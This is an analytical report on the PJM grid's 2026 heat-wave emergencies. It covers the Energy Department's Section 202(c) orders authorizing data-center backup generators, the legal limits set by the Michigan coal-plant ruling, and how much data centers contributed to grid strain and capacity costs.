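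The peak was below what PJM had expected for an ordinary summer, but neighboring grids to the south and west were hotter and were buying its power. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026) lists these exports as one reason for the emergency steps, along with limits on power lines and plants. PJM was therefore requiring some of its own customers to cut back while it sent power elsewhere. It would probably not have moved data centers to diesel while it was still exporting power, because its procedure calls for recalling exports first.

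The heat of September 15 to 18 arrived after power plant owners had begun their fall maintenance. Wright issued an order for September 17 and 18. Demand peaked on September 17 at just under 127,000 megawatts, about 35,000 megawatts below the July 2 peak. But 37,916 megawatts of generation, or 20.7 percent of PJM's capacity, was out of service on September 18. Dajewski told members that PJM had to allow the maintenance at some point and could not "simply defer" the outages "indefinitely".

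Those figures imply total capacity of about 183,000 megawatts. If outages were similar on the day of the peak, PJM had about 18,000 megawatts more than its customers were using. The same calculation for the May heat wave gives a margin of only about 6,500 megawatts. A general shortage of power plants therefore does not explain PJM's difficulties in September well. In its review, PJM points to exports, the loss of solar output after sunset, and congested transmission lines into Washington, Maryland and Virginia.

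In the Carolinas, Duke Energy had received orders in June and July that covered only power plants. The July order, which the Department of Energy (2026) issued on the day of PJM's highest demand, let specified units exceed their permit limits. In September, Duke Energy (2026) also asked to use "large non-essential customer-owned backup generators". Wright agreed in the Department of Energy's *Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC Order No. 202-26-43* (2026), which was in effect from September 3 to 8, and issued a similar order for September 18 to 21.

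### Counting the orders

The Congressional Research Service counts seven summer orders involving backup generators, while the Department of Energy lists eight new ones from June 30 to September 18, or ten with the two extensions. The research service does not say which seven it counted, and its table of emergencies includes the events behind all eight. It may have left out the September 17 order for PJM, which it classifies as a generation shortage rather than a heat wave, or it may have counted before the last order came out.

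The research service also writes that the orders "directed" grid operators to make backup generators run, when they only authorized it.

The table includes all eight, plus an October order for PJM. Extensions appear with the orders they extended.

| Region and dates in effect | Highest reported demand | Highest reported alert | Backup Generator Warning | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, June 30 to July 7 | About 162,200 MW | EEA 2 | July 2 and 3 | Not used |
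| PJM, July 14 to 21 | 159,021 MW | EEA 1 | None | Not used |
| SPP's western area, July 20 to 21 | No figure | EEA 3, before the order took effect | Not a PJM event | No report of use |
| SPP, July 26 to August 10 (western area only from August 4) | At least 56,553 MW | Advisories below EEA 1 | Not a PJM event | None by July 27; no later report |
| PJM, September 1 to 8 | 152,518 MW | No level given; demand response called | No report | No report of use |
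| Duke Energy Carolinas, September 3 to 8 | No figure | No report | Not a PJM event | No report of use |
| PJM, September 17 to 18 | Just under 127,000 MW | No level given; demand response called | No report | No report of use |
| Duke Energy Carolinas, September 18 to 21 | No figure | No report | Not a PJM event | No report of use |
| PJM, October 13 to 16 | No figure | No report | No report | No report of use |

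The evidence is strongest for July, because PJM's log covers both of its heat waves that month. The only evidence for September is PJM's published review, which describes the demand response calls and mentions the backup generator authority but reports no warning or switch. PJM would have had little reason to leave out something it had never done before. For the Carolinas and for October, the only evidence is the lack of any report.

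Wright issued the October order on October 12, a day after PJM asked for it. It appears to be the latest such order this year. The Department of Energy's *Learn more about Emergency Response* page lists two later announcements about the mid-Atlantic grid, on November 18 and 20, but neither summary mentions backup generators. Those dates match the expiry dates of orders that kept particular power plants in Maryland and Pennsylvania available.

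### When grid operators ask for the authority

PJM requested its orders in advance so that it would have the authority if a forecast proved right or more equipment failed. It made its July 13 request two days before the expected peak, its September 16 request one day before, and its October 11 request two days before the order began. SPP's first order was the exception, since SPP had already declared an EEA 3.

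SPP's experience is a good argument for requesting federal orders early. Its western area went from EEA 1 to EEA 3 in less than half an hour, while even a fast order takes hours. But an early request relies on a forecast, and on July 15 the forecast was too high. That reliance also matters legally, because a federal appeals court ruled in September that the emergency power is for risks that need an immediate response.

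PJM now makes requests outside the hottest weeks of the year too. It made one in May, two in September and one in October. Demand peaked at 136,222 megawatts during the May heat and was lower on September 17. After the May heat, Dajewski (2026) told members in *Hot Weather Operations* that risk was "materializing in outage season" as reserves declined. If demand keeps growing faster than supply, PJM will probably make more of its requests in spring and fall.

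The number of orders is still a poor measure of how close PJM came to using data centers' generators. From June 30 to October 16, PJM held the authority for about four weeks in total, and the only two warnings it is known to have issued lasted just over five hours combined. Since mid-July, it has also requested the authority in the same letter as permit relief for power plants, and it needs that relief much more often. Adding backup generators to the letter takes almost no extra work, so PJM may keep asking for them even when it thinks it is unlikely to use them.

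## What the Federal Power Act allows, and the September 2026 court ruling

All of Wright's backup generator orders rest on Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. The July order probably met the section's definition of an emergency, even under the narrow reading that a federal appeals court adopted in September 2026. It is less certain that the section covers generators that a customer owns and uses only for itself, and less certain still that it lets a utility disconnect that customer. No court has ruled on either question.

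### What Section 202(c) says

The U.S. Code gives the government emergency power over electricity in wartime and in several peacetime situations. The peacetime grounds are "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy", a shortage of electricity, a shortage of power plants or lines, a shortage of fuel or water for the plants, and "other causes". In the July 3 extension, Wright cited all of these except the shortage of fuel or water.

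The law's text still names "the Commission," meaning the Federal Power Commission of 1935, but Congress moved its emergency power to the Energy Secretary in 1977. The Secretary can act without a request and doesn't have to give notice or hold a hearing, which is how Wright could grant PJM's September 1 request the same day.

Once the Secretary finds that an emergency exists, he can require "temporary connections of facilities" and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". He can order whatever combination of these he judges "will best meet the emergency". The Congressional Research Service reads this as broad discretion to order almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates.

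Congress added rules on pollution in 2015. Before then, an owner could break environmental law by obeying an emergency order. *House Report 112-586* (2012) describes an earlier bill with the same aim. Under the 2015 amendment, an order that conflicts with environmental law can apply "only during hours necessary to meet the emergency and serve the public interest". The department must also minimize the environmental harm and keep the order consistent with environmental rules as far as practicable. The July order fits the limit on hours well because PJM could use the generators only at or near an EEA 3.

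Such an order expires after 90 days at most, but the department can renew it for up to 90 days at a time. Wright has used seven consecutive orders to keep one Michigan coal plant open since May 2025.

An owner that breaks an environmental rule by following an order is protected from "civil or criminal liability" and from citizen suits, according to a copy of the statute that PJM (2024) posted. A summary by PolicyRisk says this protection still applies if a court later blocks the order. A data center operator would therefore not have needed to determine whether Wright's order was lawful before starting its generators.

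The protection covers only environmental law, so it would not defeat a tenant's claim for breach of contract. It also covers only what an owner does to follow an order. An operator that started its engines after PJM's Warning, but before PJM had directed anyone to run, would have had a weaker claim to protection.

When companies can't agree on payment, federal regulators set the terms after a hearing. The law firm Balch & Bingham (2026) writes that the regulators decide only how much to pay and who should bear the cost, and don't reconsider whether there was an emergency. PJM has rules specifically for the costs of Section 202(c) orders, but the Southwest Power Pool and the grid operators in New England, New York and California don't. PJM has not yet applied its rules to a data center's diesel costs.

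### How the government has used the power since 1935

The Congressional Research Service cites a count of 29 uses of the emergency power before 2000, 22 of them connected with World War II. It lists 39 events between 2000 and October 1, 2026 that led to emergency orders. By a count of its table, 23 of those events began in 2025 or 2026, compared with 16 in the previous 25 years.

The orders have varied in length. A September 2023 order for Texas applied for four hours on each of two days. Orders for two coal units in Virginia ran from June 2017 to March 2019, while workers built new transmission equipment. But the department's 1981 rules treat this authority as mainly for short emergencies. The department wrote then that a utility could get help with an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself".

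The research service calls the backup generator orders a "seemingly novel" use of the power. None of the department's orders from 2000 to 2024 had called on customers' own generators. In another recent departure from past orders, the department ordered Puerto Rico's utility in May 2025 to clear vegetation around power lines.

An unusual order can be lawful, but past practice matters in court. In its September ruling, the appeals court used the history of short-term crises to support a narrow reading of the law. The department has no history of compelling private customers to run their own generators, so it can't cite one in reply.

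### Whether the power reaches a customer's own generators

The Department of Energy addresses its legal authority in a few lines of the July extension. It calls the statute "a specific grant of authority" to have generation, delivery and transmission resources operate as the Secretary thinks best, but doesn't discuss who owns those resources. The department's best argument is that the statute doesn't discuss ownership either, and doesn't limit "generation" to utilities or to generators that feed the grid.

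PJM took the same view in January, when it told data centers that the order's language made running their generators "a requirement". The law firm Gibson Dunn advised its clients in May that grid operators, with the department's approval, "can compel into service" private backup power. Neither addressed possible objections to that reading.

Published legal commentary has focused on coal plants, so the opposing case has to draw on the statute's wording and on disputes about other matters. One argument is that Congress meant generation that supplies the grid, because the statute lists "generation" with delivery, interchange and transmission, which all involve moving power from one party to another. The provision's heading also refers to the "exchange of facilities". A diesel generator that can power only its own building does none of this. The counterargument is that the law joins the four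 words with "or", so generation alone should be enough.

A better argument is that the data center helps the grid by no longer drawing power from it, not by running the generator, and the statute doesn't mention reducing consumption. If the Secretary couldn't order a factory to shut down its machines, it would be odd if he could get the same result by ordering it to run a generator. But Wright did order generation, which the statute does mention, and that generation meets the emergency by reducing the customer's demand on the grid.

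The states' authority is a further obstacle. A data center usually buys its power at retail, and Law360's *DOE's Data Center Proposal May Spark Grid Policy Turf War* (2025) describes a decades-old view that the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales exclusively to the states. The article concerns a plan for federal regulators to set the terms on which data centers connect to the grid, so it is only an analogy. States also normally regulate generation, but the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) describes Section 202(c) as a limited power to "sidestep" that authority in an emergency. An order to generate can therefore override the states for a short time, but the opinion doesn't say that Section 202(c) also overrides their authority over retail service.

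On balance, the department has the stronger argument on running the generators, because it can point to a word in the statute. A court that reads the power narrowly could still disagree.

### Whether a utility could disconnect a data center

Disconnection is harder to justify because the statute allows the Secretary to require "connections" but doesn't mention disconnections. In June, Bryson asked Wright to confirm that utilities could disconnect large customers, but he did not say which law allowed it, and Wright's order did not settle the question.

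A utility could argue that the authority to order generation includes the means of making it happen. It could also point to the word "delivery," since requiring delivery of scarce electricity to homes means someone else has to go without it. Both arguments require a looser reading of the text than an order to start a generator does.

They also run into state rules on how a utility must treat its retail customers. PJM seemed aware of this in January, when it expected to have to coordinate more with states on the emergency procedures they regulate.

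Utilities don't need Section 202(c) to cut off customers when a blackout is unavoidable. NERC's mandatory emergency standard, which Wright cited in the extension, requires grid operators to plan for load shedding, which can include data centers. Cutting off a data center before other customers because it has generators is legally doubtful. Texas addressed part of this problem with a 2025 state law, and states in the PJM region could do the same without waiting for a court to interpret the word "delivery".

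### The Michigan coal plant ruling

J.H. Campbell, an aging coal plant in western Michigan, was due to close on May 31, 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years planning the closure and arranging replacement power. Michigan's utility regulators and MISO, the region's grid operator, had approved the plan. Eight days before the closing date, Wright ordered the plant to stay available, apparently without a request from MISO.

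Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the order in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the two sides disagreed about what counts as an "emergency". The government pointed to rising demand and the replacement of fossil fuel plants with wind and solar. The challengers replied that an emergency is sudden and imminent, and that long-range planning should address a gradual increase in risk.

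At the hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyer, Robert Stander, said the Secretary had "sole discretion" to decide how much risk was too much, Utility Dive reported. His reasons for the order included planned data centers and a NERC assessment that found an elevated risk of shortages in the region. Judge Cornelia Pillard appeared skeptical.

On September 11 the three judges unanimously vacated the order. Pillard wrote in the opinion that Section 202(c) applies when the department identifies a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity. The risk must require immediate action "by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states". Pillard also called the section "a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026), an Associated Press story.

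The D.C. Circuit based much of its reasoning on where Section 202(c) sits in the law. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily. Section 202(b) lets federal regulators compel a connection, but only if a state or utility asks. The court inferred that Section 202(c), which follows them, is for cases in which states, utilities and regional grid operators are unable or unwilling to respond. States decide which plants to build and close, so a Secretary who could reverse those decisions whenever supply looked tight would take over their planning.

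The court also found that the order described only "the mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. The order did not specify how severe a shortfall might be, when or where it might occur, or how likely it was.

A department spokesperson told the Associated Press that the emergency orders had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives, and that Campbell had supplied more than 650 megawatts every day during the winter storms. Even if the plant was useful in January 2026, that doesn't show there was an emergency in May 2025, when Wright issued the order.

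### The July order under the court's test

| What the court looked for | Michigan order, May 2025 | PJM order, June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A specific risk of a harmful shortage | General risk across the Midwest | Forecast peaks for two named days, with three zones singled out |
| A need to act immediately | A retirement planned over several years | Extreme heat expected within days |
| A need for the department to act | State regulators and the grid operator had approved the closure | The grid operator asked for help |

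The July order does much better on every row. It lasted 72 hours, and extreme weather is one of the court's examples of a proper use. States could not have solved the whole problem, because they can't waive federal emission limits and no single state controls a grid that covers 13 states. Waiting until the shortage arrived would also have been risky, because on July 2 PJM took four emergency steps in 36 minutes, less time than even a quick federal order takes.

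A challenger would still have some arguments against the order. Bryson wrote that PJM "may need" the authority, and neither his letter nor the extension estimates the chance of a blackout. PJM's own spokesperson expected enough generation for the week. The extension also spends several paragraphs on long-term concerns, including data center growth and a five-year NERC forecast. Those concerns resemble the reasons that failed in the Michigan case. But the order would probably survive because of the heat forecast.

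The extension is easier to challenge. Wright found an "abrupt, unexpected increase in demand" relative to earlier forecasts, but PJM expected demand on July 4 and 5 to be well below an ordinary summer peak. To defend the extension, the department would have to rely on plant outages and the strain of several days of heat.

Repeated requests could become the bigger legal problem. PJM requested backup generator authority seven times in 2026, not counting extensions. Each emergency may be real, but a shortage that returns every few months starts to look like something states and PJM should plan for. Wright's September 17 order would be a good target for a legal challenge, since much of the missing generation was out for fall maintenance.

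No lawsuit over the July order is publicly known. The Congressional Research Service's October report describes lawsuits over plant retirements but none over backup generators. It is unclear whether anyone asked the department to reconsider the order.

A lawsuit over the order would have been difficult to sustain. PJM never directed a data center to run its generators, so operators and neighbors could not cite fuel costs or exhaust as harm from the order. The order and its extension also expired within a week, while the ruling in the Michigan case came almost 16 months after the order it reviewed. Courts can sometimes hear disputes that keep recurring but end too soon for review, and PJM's repeated requests would help a challenger argue that this one qualifies.

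### The appeal, and the bills in Congress

On October 26 the department asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the Michigan case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that Section 202(c) does not require the Secretary to defer to the states. West Virginia and 12 other states filed a supporting brief on November 3. They argue that the ruling limits the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. No decision had been reported by early December.

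Wright has continued to use the power in the meantime, issuing three more backup generator orders after the ruling, two for PJM and one for Duke Energy. On November 13 he also issued a seventh order for the Campbell plant, which he could do because the court had vacated only the first. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that keeping the plant open has cost more than $300 million and that environmental groups were considering their legal options. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists similar department orders for coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado. If the ruling stands, those orders will be hard to defend in the same court.

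Congress could also change the law. The Congressional Research Service describes two bills:

| Bill | What it would change | Effect on an order like July's |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4337, the No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act | The department could delay a plant's retirement only if the grid operator asked and nothing else could meet the emergency. It would have to consider the effect on customers' bills before extending an order. | Small. The order did not delay a retirement, though the extension would have needed a review of costs. |
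| H.R. 7977, the Energy Bills Relief Act | The emergency would have to exist already or be due within six months. Every order would expire after 90 days, and the public would learn what compliance cost. | Small. The heat was days away and the order was short. |

Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. They respond mainly to the coal plant orders. As the research service describes them, neither would settle whether the Secretary can make a customer run its own generators, or whether a utility can disconnect a customer that refuses.

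## How much of the strain came from data centers

Data centers drew roughly 10,000 to 11,000 megawatts from the PJM grid in 2026, or 6 to 7 percent of demand at the July 2 peak. The heat wave raised demand by about the same amount above the peak PJM expects in an ordinary summer. If either had been absent, PJM would probably have had enough generation that evening to skip most of its emergency steps. Data centers mattered more in northern Virginia, where they make up a much larger share of demand and where full power lines were the main problem.

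### Days of similar heat

PJM's metered summer peak rose from 147.8 gigawatts in 2022 to 160.2 in 2025 and about 162.2 in 2026. Energy GPS attributes much of the rise to data centers, but the weather also differed from year to year, so it is better to compare days that were about equally hot. Dajewski lists the high temperature on past hot days, averaged across PJM and weighted by where people use power, along with an index of heat and humidity. The peaks below are metered, or appear to be for the oldest days.

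| Date | Average high | Heat and humidity index | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 17, 2012 | 96°F | 83 | 154.3 GW |
| July 18, 2013 | 93°F | 83 | 157.5 GW |
| July 25, 2016 | 93°F | 83 | 150.2 GW |
| July 16, 2024 | 93°F | 83 | 152.6 GW |
| June 23, 2025 | 95°F | 84 | 160.2 GW |
| July 1, 2026 | 95°F | 84 | 161.6 GW |

June 23, 2025, and July 1, 2026, were equally hot by both measures, but demand was 1,400 megawatts higher in 2026. Part of the gap arose because demand response lowered the 2025 figure, which would otherwise have been about 160,600 megawatts, while PJM called no demand response on July 1, 2026. Customers therefore wanted about 1,000 megawatts, or 0.6 percent, more than a year earlier. Two days are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that a year of growth mattered much less than the weather.

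The rise in demand the next day supports this, because new data centers can't explain such a large jump overnight. From July 1 to July 2, the average high rose from 95 degrees to a record 97, and PJM's estimate of what demand would have been without demand response rose by about 6,600 megawatts. If customers made only half the cuts PJM expected, the rise would still have been about 3,700 megawatts.

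On days that averaged 93 degrees, customers used 4,900 megawatts less in 2024 than in 2013, even though many data centers opened in between. Other demand must have fallen, probably because of rooftop solar and more efficient appliances and lighting, so growth in total demand understates what data centers added.

According to Modo Energy, an analytics firm, PJM forecasts that large customers, mainly data centers, will add a further 35.1 gigawatts to peak demand between 2026 and 2031. PJM expects total peak demand to grow by 34.6 gigawatts, which means demand from all other customers would shrink slightly.

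### How much power data centers use

No one has published a meter reading of data center demand for the evening of July 2, but several estimates give its approximate size. In a May 2026 report on the accuracy of its forecasts, PJM (2026) gave utility figures that add up to about 8,200 megawatts at the July 2025 peak, though the real total was higher because several utilities supplied no data. In October 2026, Souder put data center demand already on the system at about 11,000 megawatts. A month later, PJM (2026) gave a figure of around 10,000 megawatts for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more, excluding smaller data centers.

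PJM had forecast slightly more data center demand, 11,993 megawatts, when it bought supply for the year that began in June 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics.

At the forecast summer peak, 11,000 megawatts covers the electricity use of about 4.7 million people. The table compares data center demand with the other pressures on the grid on July 2.

| Pressure on July 2 | Approximate size |
|---|---|
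| Demand above PJM's forecast for an ordinary summer peak, mostly from heat | 11,800 MW |
| All data center demand | 10,000 to 11,000 MW |
| Plant outages beyond the normal summer level | 5,600 MW |
| One year's growth in total demand, at similar heat | 1,000 MW |

Subtracting either of the first two figures from the unrestricted peak leaves about 156,000 to 158,000 megawatts, close to an ordinary summer peak. But without data centers, PJM would not have had 11,000 extra megawatts to spare, because owners with fewer customers would have closed more power plants or built fewer.

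### How much of the demand is AI

Nobody appears to have measured how much of PJM's data center demand comes from AI. A utility's meter records a building's power use but not what its computers are doing, and one data center may train an AI model, stream video and store bank records.

The available estimates come from models. PJM hired the consulting firm Charles River Associates to forecast data center demand. Stover and Patria (2026, *LAS Meeting*) presented the firm's method to PJM's forecasting subcommittee in August. They divide national demand into ordinary computing, AI training, and inference (running trained models to answer users).

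For ordinary computing, they measured average growth from 2015 to 2021 and assumed it continued. They stopped at 2021 because data center companies first mentioned AI investments in their investor memos in 2022. For AI, they estimated how much computation AI models and their users require, then how many chips that takes and how much electricity the chips draw. They started from 700 watts per chip and added 84 percent for the rest of the server.

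Small changes in these assumptions could move a lot of demand from one category to another. The method counts some ordinary cloud computing as AI if cloud computing also grew faster after 2021, and it may count some AI as ordinary computing if companies run it in older buildings. The forecast also has inference growing 75 percent a year until 2032 from a small base, so an error in today's figure would quickly become large.

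Stover and Patria estimate that PJM has 35 percent of the North American data center market, counting sites under construction. Multiplying a national AI estimate by 35 percent would give a rough figure for PJM, but that figure would measure data center capacity, not the power drawn on July 2. It is reasonable to say that AI is driving much of the planned growth, but there is little evidence that it caused any particular share of July's strain.

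### Constant demand on a hot evening

Air conditioning pushes demand to its peak on a few hot afternoons and evenings. Data centers use nearly the same amount of power all day and all year, so they add to the total that power plants must supply at the peak, but they don't explain why demand rises on a hot day.

This matters most in the evening, as solar output fades. Offices use less power as people go home, but data centers still needed about 11,000 megawatts at the July 2 net load peak. That was roughly 7 percent of what plants other than wind and solar had to supply. A solar farm that matched a data center's use at noon couldn't power it at nightfall without batteries.

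The growth in PJM's demand already looks fairly constant across the day. Through July 6, average hourly demand was 2.9 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Monitoring Analytics. It grew by 3.4 percent in off-peak hours and 2.3 percent in peak hours. Weather affects these figures too, but growth from air conditioning would normally be larger in peak hours.

PJM's long-term forecast is even clearer. From 2026 to 2036, PJM expects the summer peak to rise by 65,733 megawatts and yearly electricity use by 581,554 gigawatt-hours:

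581,554,000 megawatt-hours ÷ 65,733 megawatts ≈ 8,850 hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so PJM is in effect forecasting new demand that never turns off.

Constant demand also leaves less room for maintenance in spring and fall. Souder wrote that more than 61,000 megawatts of generation was out of service during the week of October 12, leaving PJM with 66 percent of its fleet. More than two-thirds of that capacity was out for planned maintenance or construction. PJM called on demand response on October 13 and 14, when the weather was warm but not extreme. It did not use its authority over backup generators on those days and had never used it before.

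PJM activated demand response on 15 days in 2025 and 2026 combined, compared with eight from 2015 through 2024. Souder attributes the increase partly to data centers and partly to unseasonable weather.

### Why northern Virginia is different

The local problem that led to both Backup Generator Warnings depended on demand on the Virginia side of the congested power lines. Data centers' average share of demand across PJM is therefore a poor measure of their part in it.

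In the Dominion zone, utilities reported 5,563 megawatts of data center demand at the July 2025 peak, or 68 percent of the total reported across PJM. The zone's total demand rose by 1,784 megawatts, or 7 percent, on the afternoon of July 2, 2026, which implies a peak of about 27,000 megawatts. At their 2025 level, data centers would have made up about a fifth of that peak. If the zone had 62 to 68 percent of the roughly 11,000 megawatts of data center demand Souder reported, their share was 25 to 28 percent.

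The Dominion zone includes several utilities. Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion Energy's data center practice, told PJM that the company's own data center customers used 4 gigawatts at the 2025 peak. He said Virginia's data center market was larger than the next five US markets combined.

Three weeks after the heat wave, at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in the Dominion zone led about 3,800 megawatts of demand to switch to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called it the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. The likely cause was how data center equipment responds to a brief dip in voltage. The unplanned transfer was larger than PJM's highest estimate of what all its emergency generators in demand response could have replaced.

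Northern Virginia will probably remain the most crowded area for some time. The EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, reports that PJM expects summer peak demand to grow more in the Dominion zone than in any other zone between 2026 and 2030. Data centers are also spreading, and PJM forecasts that Dominion's share of large new demand will fall from about 62 percent in 2026 to 36 percent in 2030 as other areas grow faster. That would make demand less concentrated in Virginia without reducing the total PJM has to supply.

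### Supply and reserve margins

Supply has also fallen, because companies have been closing old power plants faster than they can connect new ones. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission describes retirements and slow construction as long-term trends, which now coincide with the region's first rapid growth in demand in nearly 20 years, brought by data centers.

Little new generation is on the way in PJM. Its July 2026 auction attracted 524.7 megawatts of new plants and upgrades to existing ones, down from 2,668 megawatts two auctions earlier, Power Magazine reported. Between the last two auctions, PJM's forecast of data center demand rose by about 4,400 megawatts, more than eight times the new capacity in the July auction. Stover and Patria list shortages of gas turbines, long connection queues, permits, pipelines and transmission lines among the obstacles to building more. Most of these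 obstacles also affect other parts of the country.

Planners summarize the balance with a reserve margin:

reserve margin = (supply − expected demand) ÷ expected demand

The 26 percent margin in NERC's summer assessment was well above the 18.6 percent that ReliabilityFirst gives as PJM's requirement. But PJM's figures for generation and peak demand give a margin of only 15 percent. NERC normally subtracts demand response from expected demand before calculating the margin, and doing the same with PJM's figures would raise it from 15 to about 21 percent. The rest of the difference probably comes from how NERC and PJM count supply.

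NERC's 3.8 percent margin for extreme conditions would be about 6,400 megawatts at July 2's level of demand. In theory, that is enough to avoid blackouts if power lines can deliver it.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Summer 2026 Assessment* (2026), published in May, listed New England, western Texas and the Northwest as places that might have trouble in extreme conditions, but not PJM. In mid-July, Texas broke its demand record without taking any emergency steps. Storrow (2026), in *Extreme heat offers sneak peak of grid’s data center challenges*, credits the state's large supply of solar power and batteries, which PJM lacks. Texas is also a hub of the data center boom, so rapid growth doesn't by itself produce emergencies.

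PJM's highest hourly solar output rose from 1,879 megawatts in 2020 to 14,348 in the first half of 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics. But solar still supplied only 3.5 percent of PJM's electricity in 2026.

### The capacity auction and household bills

PJM holds auctions to secure electricity supply in advance, known as capacity, and customers pay for it through their electricity suppliers. PJM (2026) announced the results of its latest auction on July 14, less than two weeks after the heat wave. It bought 138,318 megawatts for the year starting in June 2028, which left it 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. The price reached the federally approved cap of about $325 per megawatt per day.

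Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total cost, or 38.2 percent, to data centers. For the last four auctions combined, the figure is $29.4 billion, or 46.2 percent.

These percentages are much larger than data centers' share of demand because most sellers in the auction get the same price. Suppose PJM needs 100 units of capacity at $100 each, or $10,000 in total. New customers then raise the need to 105 units, and PJM has to accept a more expensive offer that lifts the price to $150. The 5 percent rise in demand has increased the total cost by more than 57 percent, to $15,750. The original customers now pay $15,000 for their 100 units, up from $10,000.

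The monitor's estimate compares the actual auction with a hypothetical one in which PJM expected no data centers. In that case, some plant owners might have closed their plants instead of offering them, and prices would have fallen less than the estimate implies. But the price cap held down the actual cost, so the effect could have been larger without it.

The estimate also covers data centers that don't exist yet. PJM's forecast for 2028 included 21,470 megawatts of data center demand, about twice what was on the system in October 2026. If many of the planned sites are never built, customers will have paid to prepare for demand that didn't occur.

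The wholesale cost of power in PJM averaged $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. The monitor attributes $11.11 of the 2026 figure to data centers' effect on capacity prices. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 a month for this if its supplier passed on the full cost. Many suppliers buy power under longer contracts, so the actual amount varies.

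Capacity accounted for less than half of the increase in wholesale costs. It rose by about $13 per megawatt-hour, while the cost of electricity itself rose by about $23. Data centers may also have caused some of that $23 increase. The monitor's estimate leaves out their effect on energy and transmission prices, according to Utility Dive.

PJM's estimates of the effect on bills sound smaller because they cover only the increase from one auction to the next. Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction* reports that PJM expected the auction for the year starting in June 2026 to raise some customers' bills by 1.5 to 5 percent. The total cost had already jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in the previous auction, Utility Dive reported.

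Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to buy capacity for data centers in an auction separate from the main one, so that they would pay for their own. This would protect other customers' bills, but someone would still have to build the power plants.

### New rules for connecting data centers

On June 18, less than two weeks before the July order, federal regulators at FERC ordered PJM and the five other regional grid operators they regulate to justify or change their rules for connecting data centers, factories and other large customers. The operators had 60 days to respond, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*, and 30 days to report on whether there would be enough generation for existing and new large customers.

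FERC's six show-cause orders did not themselves change any rates or connection rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). They therefore could not have affected what happened in July. On the day it issued them, FERC also ruled on a long-running dispute about data centers that share a site with a power plant, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

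In 2025, PJM's members considered 12 proposals for dealing with large new customers, and none won a supermajority, according to PJM. The board then chose a plan itself. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes PJM's response by August 2026 as a combination of new curtailment rules, an extra purchase of generation, faster connections for power plants and market changes.

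The curtailment rules are the Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS) that PJM proposed after the heat wave. The extra purchase, called the Reliability Backstop Procurement, is the delayed auction for new power supplies. It is meant to pay for plants that the regular auctions have failed to attract. Souder also lists a faster process for large state-backed projects and a process for matching new data centers with new power supplies. None of these is likely to add much generation before the next few summers.

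On November 16, PJM asked FERC to approve a rule requiring computing sites of at least 50 megawatts to stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage and frequency. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would generally have a year from January 16, 2027. PJM believes the rule would have reduced the effects of the July 22 accident.

PJM would therefore need data centers to stay on the grid when the voltage dips briefly, and to leave it within 15 minutes when PJM issues a Backup Generator Action. Both are technically possible, but operators may have to change equipment they set up only to protect their own servers.

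### Whether the grid can meet the planned growth

Mark Christie, a Republican former federal energy regulator, praised PJM for getting through the heat wave, telling Storrow that it was a "tremendous challenge, and they met it." But Dominion has requests to connect 70 gigawatts of data centers, and Christie said that adding this much demand to a similar heat wave would leave PJM "nowhere near meeting demand."

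The 70 gigawatts is a poor forecast. It comes from requests filed with Dominion and is nearly three times the most power the utility's customers have ever used at once, according to *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (JoJack, 2026). Developers often explore several sites for one project, and some projects never get built. PJM expects up to 30 gigawatts of new large computing sites across its whole region by 2030.

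PJM's January 2026 forecast for the 2028 summer peak was 4,414 megawatts below the previous year's, partly because PJM now requires firmer commitments before counting a data center in its near-term forecasts. PJM still expects peak demand to grow by 3.6 percent a year over the next decade, compared with 0.3 percent in its 2021 forecast (Behr 2026, *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*).

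Christie's argument holds even with PJM's lower number. Adding 30,000 megawatts to the unrestricted peak on July 2 gives about 198,000 megawatts, well above the 180,200 megawatts of generation PJM had in summer 2026 before subtracting any outages. PJM would need much more supply, or data centers that use much less grid power on the hottest days.

PJM's reserve margin is shrinking. Utility Dive reported a margin of 18.9 percent from the auction for the year starting in June 2026, and Energy GPS puts it at about 14.7 percent for the year starting in June 2028. In a longer-term assessment, ReliabilityFirst warns that PJM could miss its reliability targets by the end of the decade if new plants are late and more old ones close.

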